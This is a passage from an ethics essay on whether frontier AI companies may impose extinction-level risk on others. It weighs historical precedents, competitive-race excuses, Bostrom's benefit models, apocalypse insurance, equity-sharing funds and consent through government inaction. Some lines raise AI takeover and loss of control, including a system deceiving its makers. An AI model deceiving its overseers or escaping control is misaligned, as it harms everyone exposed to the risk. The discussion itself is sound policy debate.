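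Two months later the International Court of Justice gave its opinion on climate change. Law students in the Pacific had started the campaign for it, and Vanuatu had led the effort to win the General Assembly's support. The judges held unanimously that states must take appropriate care to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies. A state that fails to do so, for instance in how it licenses or subsidises fossil fuel production, may commit a wrongful act. It may then owe reparation if an injured state can show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between that act and the injury.

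The Court said that the wrongful act is breaching the duty of care, not emitting greenhouse gases in itself. It drew on an older principle, also recognised in its nuclear opinion, that states must ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states. The opinion is advisory, so it isn't binding, and it doesn't mention AI. Still, it would be odd if a government had to take care that a power company doesn't harm foreigners but could ignore an AI company that says it might kill them.

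### Did the world accept these risks?

The defender's argument requires that people accepted the earlier risks, but mostly they just lived through them. The Trinity test was secret, so nobody outside the project could accept it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better example of acceptance, but the states that signed it were promised disarmament in return. Fossil fuels come closest to a risk people chose, but the biggest users passed much of the danger to others. Even if humanity did accept any of these risks, that wouldn't show that it accepts the risk from AI.

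Humanity's survival so far is also weaker evidence than it seems that such risks are safe to take, because if one had caused human extinction, nobody would be alive to observe it.

The critic's argument is better, but it doesn't apply equally to everything in this history. The physicists behaved fairly well when they considered whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. One raised the worry, others checked it and, at least in the surviving report, they leaned towards overstating the danger. An equally reassuring calculation from AI developers would remove most of the complaint about the size of the risk, but not the complaint about who decides. It was more clearly wrong to expose residents to fallout without warning them, and for Exxon to spread doubt about climate change. Deterrence remains disputed. It may have prevented a third world war, in which case giving it up early would have been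 a terrible mistake, but there is no way to test this.

### Where AI differs

| | Who decided | Did they intend harm? | Speed and reversibility | What they expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igniting the atmosphere | Government scientists | No | Sudden and final | Extremely unlikely |
| Nuclear deterrence | Governments | Yes, if the threat failed | Sudden, with possible recovery for survivors | Kennedy: one in three to even odds of war in 1962 |
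| Fossil emissions | Companies, with governments and customers | No | Gradual and partly reversible | Warming, which Exxon's scientists predicted fairly well |
| Catastrophe from AI | Companies | No | Possibly sudden, and final | Often 10% or more, with varying definitions |

Kennedy could partly answer the charge of illegitimacy because American voters had chosen him to make decisions about war and could replace him, whereas AI executives answer to boards and investors. The difference is smaller for someone in Brazil, who had no vote in either case. A state's authority covers its own citizens, so even a nuclear programme that every American supported would have needed further justification to everyone else.

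AI developers compare favourably with nuclear states on intention, because a government that aims missiles at a city is using the people there as hostages, which is wrong even apart from the risk that it will fire. But deterrence can be defended in a way that AI development can't. A nuclear threat protects a state only because it is dangerous, whereas an AI system that could cure diseases would be just as valuable without a 10% chance of killing everyone. The danger is a defect in the product, so developers owe an explanation of why they can't fix it before going further.

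Gradual harm gives people time to change their minds. Almost 66 years passed between Teller's warning to the oil industry and the Court's climate opinion, and in that time scientists measured the warming, governments signed treaties and engineers made solar power cheap. Much of the damage will last for centuries, but countries can still close coal plants. If the danger from AI comes as soon as Christiano fears, there won't be time for such a gradual response.

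The strongest argument against citing Trinity as a precedent in AI developers' favour is their own predictions. Bethe was confident that the bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere, and he had a physical argument for this. Hubinger isn't similarly confident that superintelligence won't cause a catastrophe, and under the rule in Compton's memoir, nobody could build it until someone had ruled that out.

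## Is a developer excused because others would take the risk anyway?

Oppenheimer and Compton kept working on the bomb partly because German scientists might have been building one too. AI developers have given the same kind of reason from the start. In a May 2015 email later made public in a lawsuit, Altman told Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In November 2026 Amodei wrote that the founders of Anthropic believed a careful company could "reduce the overall risk from AI" below what it would have been without them.

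If rivals will build the same systems at about the same time, a company that drops out saves nobody. It also gives up its influence over how the others behave, and its customers and researchers may go to a more reckless competitor. A company that quits on principle might therefore make everyone else slightly less safe, even though it no longer takes part in imposing the risk.

### How much difference one company makes

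A developer's marginal risk is how much its participation changes the probability of catastrophe, and it can be positive or negative. Suppose the other companies would create a 20% chance of catastrophe by themselves and, for simplicity, that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. If a careful company's entry lowers the chance to 18%, its marginal risk is minus two percentage points and it averts 160 million expected deaths. If its entry instead raises the chance to 21%, it adds 80 million.

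Outsiders would have trouble telling these two companies apart, since both might publish safety research and employ worried people. The first might remove four percentage points of risk through better methods and a good example, and add two by speeding up the race, while the second might remove two and add three. These differences are much smaller than the uncertainty in anyone's p(doom).

The answer also depends on what the company itself would otherwise do. Amodei compares the present with a world in which Anthropic never existed, but the company has existed since 2021, and its decision now is whether to train the next model, and how soon. If its safety research lowers the risk by four points and its racing raises it by two, the net reduction of two points can justify the racing only if the research depends on the racing. Amodei thinks it partly does, because a leading company has more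 influence on the others.

### Evidence on safety and speed

Amodei calls this influence a "race to the top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In a public example, he committed Anthropic on 12 September 2026 to giving outside evaluators ongoing access. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reports that Altman quickly committed OpenAI to the same thing. OpenAI did respond, but its commitment doesn't by itself make its models safer.

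Building powerful models can also help with safety research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers measured the gap between how well the weak supervisor did alone and how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. Two people recovered about 23% of that gap in a week. Agents running on Claude recovered 97% in 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models, and people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The experiment is decent evidence that good models help safety researchers, but a safety group could perhaps rent such a model instead of building one.

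Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Anthropic reports that the length of the tasks AI models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, down from seven. In the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. These figures show that progress is speeding up, but not how much slower it would have been without Anthropic.

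The industry's history is a little discouraging. OpenAI's founders were worried about Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and Musk presented xAI as a safer alternative to both. They all thought they would be more careful than the companies already in the race, and each new company added another competitor.

Arguing for a slowdown, Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could "greatly reduce the risk". If so, a company that brought those capabilities forward by a year may have raised the risk a great deal. His partial answer is that extra time would have helped little in 2023, because researchers couldn't learn much about alignment from the weak models of the time. That may excuse some early acceleration, but not acceleration in 2026.

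Nobody has measured either quantity, because there is no world without Anthropic to compare with this one. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, claims that the company lowers the risk, but Karpf points out that it has been boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Amodei could still be right, but the company has so much money at stake that other people have good reason to want an independent estimate.

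### Harms that companies do together

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagines 100 hungry bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. They feel guilty, so on their next raid each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit says he has harmed nobody, yet the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover counts each bandit's fraction of the harm, so taking a hundredth of a lunch from each of 100 people adds up to taking a whole lunch.

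Glover's answer is effective against a company that calls its contribution too small to matter, since adding a tenth of a percentage point to the risk of extinction would mean 8 million expected deaths. The answer is less effective against a company that says a replacement would do exactly the same thing, because then the company's share of the harm would occur anyway.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If that excused them, neither would have done anything wrong, which is absurd. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. He defined the people who together do the harm as the smallest group that would have prevented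 it if they had all acted differently.

Five AI companies could be in a similar position. Here are some invented numbers for the risk when some of them leave:

| Companies still building | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5 | 20% |
| 4 | 19.5% |
| 3 | 18.5% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 1 | 11% |
| 0 | 2% |

While all five are building, any one of them can truthfully say that leaving would lower the risk by only half a point. If they all left, it would fall by 18 points, which is 1.44 billion expected deaths. Adding up the five half-points accounts for only 2.5 of those 18 points. Marginal risk is therefore a useful guide for one company deciding alone, but a poor measure of what the companies are responsible for together. (Half a point is also only "little" by comparison, since it comes to 40 million expected deaths.)

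A company that actually lowers the risk has a better defence. In another of Parfit's cases, one person tricks a victim into drinking a poison that will soon cause a painful death, and a second person kills the victim painlessly before the poison takes effect. The second person hasn't made things worse. A careful developer could say the same about joining a race, but only if it hadn't helped to start it. Anthropic can't use this defence if Coxon is right that its leaders largely started the race towards self-improving AI.

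### Lowering a risk without the authority to impose it

Philosophers distinguish a justification, which means the act was not wrong, from an excuse, which means the act was wrong but the person deserves less blame. A witness who lies in court because a gang has threatened her children has an excuse. A company may be justified if it lowers the total risk, but pressure from competitors is at most a weak excuse. Russell thinks investors would fire an executive who pulled out of the AI race alone, but losing a well-paid job is much less serious than a threat to one's children.

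Even if a developer is fully justified in taking a risk, that doesn't give it the authority to impose the risk on others. Suppose several factories burn waste next to a town without permits, and a newcomer buys one and fits good filters. The air gets cleaner, and she may have been right to buy the factory. But the residents can still ask who gave her permission to burn waste there, and the filters don't entitle her to decide how much smoke they should breathe or to build a second furnace.

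A company that lowers the risk from 20% to 18% benefits people, but it also helps decide that 18% is acceptable. OpenAI seems to accept in principle that individual labs shouldn't make such decisions. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi quotes Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI, as saying the company's position is that democratic processes should settle the pace of progress, rather than individual labs.

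### Is the race inevitable?

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei called the period ahead "both turbulent and inevitable". He thought that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable" because the recipe for building powerful systems was so simple. Eight months later he wrote that companies must slow down, and he gave reasons for the change. In November he still described stopping or pausing as "infeasible and undesirable". But in less than a year, one of the best-informed people in the industry had gone from dismissing a substantial slowdown to proposing some slowdown, which is a reason to be cautious about calling anything in this field inevitable.

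Frontier developers also faced interruptions in 2026. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that Altman said the Hugging Face attack forced OpenAI to pause its model training. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of another model. Both companies survived, but these episodes were short and the government restricted releases rather than research, so they don't prove that a long slowdown would hold. They do show that the US government can hold back a frontier developer.

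Scientists have also sometimes held back. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different species. Their colleagues largely complied until scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, the following year. AI companies would find this harder because they have far more money at stake. But regulation can change what is profitable, which is why Karpf denies that AI's future is inevitable.

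A company that fears a catastrophe may prefer a world in which everyone slows down even to one in which it wins. Such a company races only because it expects the others to. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Axios instead describes the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the others do, even though all end up worse off than if none had raced. An assurance game is easier to escape because the players mainly need good evidence that the others have slowed down too, rather than the penalties for cheating that a prisoner's dilemma requires.

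Russell's conversations suggest an assurance game, in which each company would disarm if it trusted the others to do the same. In AFP's *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, he says that some company heads have publicly said they want to disarm and others have told him so privately. This is one man's account, and the executives might feel differently about a promise that cost them billions. If he is right, though, inspectors whom every company trusts could do a lot to help them disarm.

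The claim that no company can slow down alone is least true of the leading company. Willison (2026) quotes a proposal that the lab with the best model should let everyone else use it but not use it for its own frontier AI research. The proposal's author says that the frontier would then stop advancing "by definition", but a rival could use the model to overtake the leader. Until one did, the leader could slow the frontier without anyone else's agreement.

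### A duty to help others stop

Throughout 2026, people leading AI companies asked for help in slowing the race between them. On 4 June, Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", Semafor reported. According to Fortune, this would require several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in several countries, to stop on the same terms.

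On 28 July, 1,224 employees of frontier companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but didn't yet ask anyone to slow down. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both their companies endorsed it. In an early count that thezvi reproduces, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff.

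Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the AI race, thought the wording was too soft. He wrote that if experts disagreed this badly about whether a bridge was safe, the authorities would close it immediately. He has a point, but the vaguer wording probably attracted more signatures, and thezvi thinks the tradeoff was worth it.

In early September Pachocki went further and wrote that he hoped for "voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace" until the industry had shared safety standards (quoted in Sloan 2026, *Pacing consensus*). Amodei's plan followed on 12 September, with three steps: embedded evaluators at each company, agreed limits among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. The first was the only step Anthropic committed to taking alone.

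On 23 September, Amodei and Altman took their appeal to the United Nations Security Council, where Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI." *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that both men asked for international safeguards and that Amodei wanted common standards for testing models. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed that governments couldn't leave the job to the companies. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, replied that worries about losing control to AI were "not a reason to pause its further development".

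A company that says it would stop if others did has a duty to help get everyone to stop. Suppose a fisherman on an overfished lake says he would gladly catch less if everyone else did, but then pays someone to defeat a proposal for quotas. He can no longer blame the other fishermen, because he is helping to preserve the situation he uses as his excuse.

The companies' records are mixed. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accuses technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. But Altman says OpenAI helped shape the wording of the July statement and that he has talked to White House officials about the need to slow down. In September, Musk wrote that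 "Dario is right", although in July thezvi had found SpaceX, which now includes Musk's AI business, conspicuously missing from the list of signatories.

Anthropic has probably done the most. It has begun working with embedded evaluators, and in November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law that would include limits on how fast AI systems improve themselves. It is also still building frontier models. The conditional support it gave in June for a pause looks less like an offer now that Amodei has called a pause undesirable.

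A more useful offer would name the rivals that must sign, the limit they would all accept and the inspectors the company would trust. Some US states have made a similar conditional commitment. They have agreed to give their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once enough states have joined to control a majority of electors, so no state has to go first. Anthropic's condition in June had roughly this form, but "well-resourced labs" is vague enough that the company could later say the wrong labs had stopped.

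American antitrust law is an obstacle because it restricts agreements between competitors, and Amodei has asked the government for waivers. But the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws have called on the labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026).

The Manhattan Project shows that people who start dangerous work because of a rival may not stop when the rival does. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined because he feared a German bomb, and he left in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up trying to build one. Many of his colleagues had joined for the same reason, but almost all of them stayed. If AI companies intend to stop when their rivals do, they should write down the terms now rather than rely on private promises to themselves.

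### The argument about China

American officials usually cite a different rival, China. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", Axios reported. He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". Amodei also says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The worry is reasonable, since a dictatorship with superintelligence might be impossible to overthrow.

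This argument is stronger for misuse than for loss of control. If nobody can control a superintelligence, it makes little difference which country built it. An American lead reduces the risk of losing control only if American companies use some of that lead to proceed carefully. Bessent's remark assumes that whoever builds superintelligence first will be able to control it, but Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan for ensuring that.

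Bessent's view has some historical support. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972, then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. But the treaty did not provide for inspections, so its failure is more a reason to insist on verification than to give up on agreements.

Chinese developers can make Bessent's argument about the United States, and Kratsios's speech to the Security Council would be good evidence for it. If each country is right that the other won't stop, they are in the position of Parfit's two gunmen, and neither is excused by the other's refusal to stop. American calls for a pause can also look self-serving from abroad if the pause would keep the leading developer ahead. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly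 filed to sell shares, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, days before its June appeal.

In July, a group of researchers proposed a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Under their plan, companies in several countries would scale up slowly, and the move to superintelligence would take perhaps a decade instead of a year. The employees who signed the July statement admit that the tools for this don't exist yet, but the two governments have started talking. In November, Amodei praised the White House for taking steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

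Bessent may well be right that China wouldn't stop today based on an American promise. But that doesn't settle whether it would accept a slowdown that both sides could check, and nobody will find out unless one government proposes it to the other.

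## Do shared benefits justify the risk?

A developer that can't show it makes everyone safer can still argue that the benefits justify the risk. These would include the cures that Amodei expects within a decade and the enormous economic growth that executives predict. Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a superintelligence that shared human aims could also protect against other dangers by helping to prevent wars and counter new biological weapons.

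AI has already brought some benefits. AFP reported in November 2026 that the three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's hurricane model are as accurate, on average, as earlier models' two-day forecasts, which gives people on the coast an extra day to leave. In September, Insilico Medicine dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of a drug it found with AI to treat lung scarring. Phase 3 is usually the last stage before approval, and nobody knows yet whether the drug will pass.

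### Deaths from delay

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have a risky operation, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths, so holding back has a death toll too.

Bostrom starts with a simple model that counts only people alive now. Suppose the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, average life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, people can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 more years, which is more than 40 if x is below about 97%. Even if success added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33%. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

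Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. If a 10% risk falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year cuts it by one percentage point, which prevents 80 million expected deaths. But in his simplest timing model, 2.5% of people, or 200 million, die during that year, so it is better to launch at once.

That 2.5% is too high for a short delay. Bostrom gets it by giving everyone the same one-in-40 chance of dying each year, whereas most people alive today will die decades from now. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. With that number, waiting a year comes out slightly ahead, even if a launch would end all deaths immediately. (His more detailed models often favour a pause of months or a few years once a system is ready, before its full release.)

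Nicholas Decker argues in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that everyone alive is going to die anyway, so extinction is only "the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen", and that the dead can't mind being dead. If the choice is between stopping AI entirely and developing it at a substantial risk of extinction, he would develop it. He also believes that people now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality.

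The argument about shuffling deaths would also excuse murder. A man who poisons a 20-year-old has only moved a death to an earlier date, and his victim won't mind afterwards. But the poisoner takes away the years his victim would otherwise have lived, and Decker can't dismiss those years, because he hopes to get extra years of life from AI.

Decker is guessing what people would consent to if asked, though he could be right. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, guesses the opposite. He thinks the average person wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000. Neither cites a survey. Häggström finds it shocking that Bostrom doesn't mention consent, and says developers should have the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

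### Who gets the benefits?

Bostrom's heart patient bears the risk, gets the benefit and makes the decision. With AI, everyone on Earth bears the risk, but who gets the cures depends on prices, patents and health systems. In 1996, combination therapy began to turn HIV from a usually fatal disease into a manageable one in rich countries, but in 2003 only a few per cent of the people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed the drugs were taking them.

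Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should want superintelligence sooner, because they have less to lose and more to gain. The argument is plausible for a sick person whose country can deliver the treatment. For the poor, it depends on the benefits reaching them, and Bostrom sets aside the broader question of how people would share the gains, though he notes that those who take part in a successful launch might gain disproportionate "profits and glory".

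### Waiting, or building something narrower

The benefits are a much weaker reason to accept the risk if people could get them more safely. Google DeepMind's hurricane model raises no fears of an AI takeover, and a system that designs drugs doesn't need to be able to run a company or deceive its makers. Curing ageing might take broader scientific reasoning than narrow systems can do, but every disease they cure makes it less urgent to build a general one. Bostrom accepts a version of this argument. If it became clear that treatments would soon slow ageing by 90% without superintelligence, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI, since most people would still be alive to benefit.

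Medical progress also depends on more than intelligence. Insilico's lead investigator expects approval of the lung drug to take three to four years if all goes well. A superintelligence might design a drug quickly, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and get it to patients. Bostrom makes this point about AI just short of general intelligence, yet in his basic model the death rate falls as soon as someone launches superintelligence.

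Delay has dangers besides deaths from disease. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire, such as pushing research into military programmes or turning into a permanent ban. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but they don't show that racing is safer.

### A benefit nobody asked for

Someone who declines to build a superintelligence that might cure cancer may be failing to rescue people, which can be wrong but is different from putting them in danger. Drug regulators make patients wait for trials, and some die waiting. In the late 1980s, AIDS activists fought for faster access to experimental drugs. They had a strong case, partly because they wanted to take the risk themselves, without imposing it on healthy strangers. An AI developer can't limit the danger to dying people who volunteer for it.

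In *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999), the philosopher Seana Shiffrin gives an example of an unrequested benefit. A rich man flies over an island and drops gold bars worth $5 million each, as gifts for people he can't otherwise reach. One of them breaks an islander's arm. The islander may be better off overall, but Shiffrin thinks the rich man has wronged him. In her view, a rescuer who broke his arm while dragging him, unconscious, out of danger would not have wronged him, because a rescuer may cause a small harm to prevent a greater one.

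The harm from delaying AI strengthens the developers' case most here, because it makes AI look like a way to rescue people rather than an extra benefit. But Bostrom's heart patient is awake and can answer, unlike an unconscious accident victim, so the comparison is a reason to ask people first.

### Compensation is not consent

Compensating people for a loss is different from having their permission to cause or risk it. The legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed drew a similar distinction in 1972. Under a property rule, anyone who wants something has to buy it at a price the owner accepts. Under a liability rule, someone may take or damage it without the owner's agreement and pay what a court decides it was worth. A driver who accidentally dents a parked car pays for the repair, but nobody may take a stranger's car or kidney without consent and pay for it afterwards.

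Extinction would leave nobody to compensate, and if people survived but lost control to AI, no court could enforce a judgment against it. The prospect of paying is also a weak deterrent. A company can't lose more than it owns, so a claim for billions of lives would cost its owners no more than one that just bankrupted it.

### Apocalypse insurance

Nate Soares has proposed "apocalypse insurance", under which a developer would immediately pay everyone whose life it puts at risk, and pay more if it behaved more recklessly. A company that couldn't afford this would have to stop. He reasons that someone who gambles with other people's lives, keeps the winnings and can't cover the losses is in effect stealing from them.

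The simplest way to price the risk is to multiply the probability of catastrophe by the number of people and the value of a life. For a 1% risk, 8 billion people and $1 million a life, the total is $80 trillion ($10,000 per person), roughly two-thirds of what the world produces in a year.

| Chance of killing everyone | Value of a life | Payment per person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | $1 million | $1 | $8 billion |
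| 0.01% | $1 million | $100 | $800 billion |
| 1% | $1 million | $10,000 | $80 trillion |
| 1% | $10 million | $100,000 | $800 trillion |
| 10% | $1 million | $100,000 | $800 trillion |
| 10% | $10 million | $1 million | $8,000 trillion |

Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its November 2026 public offering and a private sale alongside it. At $1 million a life, that would pay for a risk of about one in 68,000 of killing everyone. A developer that could prove its risk was one in a million could easily afford the premium, while one whose staff put it at 10% could not. Whether a developer could afford to proceed therefore depends on who estimates the probability. If regulators relied on the companies' own figures, executives would have a strong financial reason to stop being candid.

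Soares's idea drew several objections. One reader took the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate, valued the world at 20 years of its economic output, spread the payments until 2100, and got about $100 billion a year. The reader worried that by this arithmetic anyone with a one-in-25-million chance of destroying the world would owe about $1 million a year. Another objection was that a company might promise humanity 91% of a vast future fortune instead of 90% and pay nothing now. Others objected that officials could abuse a power to charge people for harm that hasn't happened. Soares replied that he was stating a principle rather than a workable policy. In practice he wants governments to enforce a worldwide halt.

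People would also ask very different prices. Someone poor might accept $10,000 for a 1% risk of death, a billionaire might refuse any sum, and Decker might pay to get superintelligence sooner. If the developer has to meet everyone's price, a single refusal blocks the project, which brings back the problem of the universal veto. If an authority sets one price for all, people who would have refused it are compensated for a risk they never consented to. Apocalypse insurance could make developers bear much more of the cost of the risk, but someone would still need the standing to set the price.

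### Promises to share the money

AI companies have promised much less than this, and for a different reason. Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI say that sharing wealth is imperative because AI could disrupt jobs and livelihoods (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public*). In June 2026 the broadcaster WBOC quoted Amodei as writing that the main challenge would be "finding a way for everyone to share in the benefits".

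An earlier idea was to commit AI companies to sharing their profits before they got rich. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposed that they sign a contract to give away part of any profits above an enormous threshold, such as 1% of the world's output. OpenAI had made a related promise in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and said the rest would go to its nonprofit. It dropped the cap in October 2025, while it was still losing money, and the nonprofit received about a quarter of the company's shares. That stake could be worth a great deal, but the public had no say in the change.

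In 2026 the discussion turned to public ownership. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposed fund to which OpenAI would donate shares, and reports that Sanders wanted to go further while Anthropic stayed out. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) reports that Altman suggested in July that leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds. None of this had happened by the autumn. Hornstein, in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*, expected some public pension plans to profit from AI shares long before such proposals took effect.

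An American fund would also leave out about 96% of the people at risk. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies may want insurance against regulation, among other things. His suspicion is reasonable, because a government that owns 5% of an AI company loses money if it slows that company down.

In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published on 18 October, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) quotes a stock market filing from eight days later, in which Anthropic reported that it had contributed the shares, about 847 million in all. At the closing price on 20 November they were worth about $75 billion, or roughly $9 for each person on Earth. Under Soares's scheme, at $1 million a life, $9 would cover a risk of about one in 110,000.

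The fund doesn't bind Anthropic very tightly. Anthropic owns it outright, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) noted that the company announced it without disclosing who would oversee or receive the money. According to the filing, Anthropic's board decides on payments until it approves a governance structure, and the shares may be donated "or otherwise sold". The board is allowed, but not required, to add up to 2% more each time the share price passes a milestone.

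Anthropic says it will dedicate about 20% of its shares to the public good. This includes employees' donations, which the company matches, and pledges by its seven co-founders, who have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, as Fortune (2026) reported. This could do a lot of good, but the fund's shares carry no vote on general matters, so giving them all to the public would not give people more say in what Anthropic builds next.

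## Have governments consented on their citizens' behalf?

Defenders of AI companies can argue that governments have given the consent that critics say is missing. Elected officials know about the risk and could forbid frontier models, but they have let development continue. Voters chose those officials to make decisions about public safety, so on this view development has the public's permission.

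Officials know about the risk. In September 2023 Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the UN General Assembly that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* recounts. Two months later 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

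Few governments could stop AI developers from imposing this risk. US officials delayed or suspended several American models in 2026, but Malawi has no such power over OpenAI, so its inaction does not show that it consented. The argument that governments consent by not intervening is most plausible for the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

### When silence counts as consent

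In the classic account of tacit consent, John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory agrees to obey its laws, even someone who only lodges there for a week or travels on the highway. David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages isn't free to leave. He compared the peasant to a man carried onto a ship asleep, who doesn't consent to the captain's rule by staying aboard when he would have to jump into the ocean and drown to leave. Hume's objection applies even more strongly to AI, because no one can emigrate from a risk to the whole planet.

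Silence can count as consent under certain conditions. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the philosopher A. John Simmons imagines a chairman who tells a meeting that he plans to move the next one to Tuesday, and asks for objections. If nobody speaks, everyone has agreed. This works because the people in the room know what he is asking, have a real chance to object, and won't suffer much for doing so. Silence about AI has to meet roughly the same conditions to count as consent.

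The American public is partly informed about the risk and the government's response to it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but people know much less about what their government is doing. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary system for federal reviews of frontier models. The administration kept the details confidential, so voters can hardly approve the review process. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent on 9 September, asked President Trump to publish the details.

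The argument fails on the second condition. Nobody has asked American voters whether they accept the risk. They choose between candidates who differ on taxes, immigration and much else, and a voter who wants slower AI may find that neither candidate offers it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 23% of adults trust the Democrats more on AI, 21% trust the Republicans more, and 39% trust neither party.

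Anyone can easily object by writing to a senator. But a letter about AI is one of many, so it is less likely to change anything than an objection in Simmons's meeting, where one person might get the date changed.

Even if legislators, unlike voters, had every chance to act, that doesn't make their inaction a decision. The US Supreme Court warned in a 1990 pension insurance case that "several equally tenable inferences" may be drawn when Congress does nothing. Some members may oppose a bill, others may want a stronger one, and the session may end before they agree. Two state legislatures did pass bans on releasing dangerous AI models, and it would be strange to count the failure of those bans as the legislators' consent. California's 2024 bill would have stopped developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, but the governor vetoed it, objecting that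 it singled out large models regardless of how people used them. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025, but the governor signed the bill only after legislators agreed to drop the ban.

### A billion users

Another version of the argument relies on people's own use of AI rather than on their governments' consent. More than a billion people use AI, most of them by choice, and surely they would stop if they feared it.

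The journalist Sigal Samuel argued in Vox in 2024 that using AI doesn't amount to consenting to its development. She wrote that many users don't know the technology's downsides, and some use it only because they fear falling behind at work, just as she stays on a social network she would rather leave. She added that someone who is glad to have a chatbot write a grocery list hasn't agreed to the larger project of building a machine that outperforms people at everything. Her point about ignorance is weaker now that the danger is in the news every week, but her last point still holds, even if users' payments help fund that project.

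In any case, users could accept the danger only for themselves, not for the almost seven billion people who don't use AI.

### What governments have permitted

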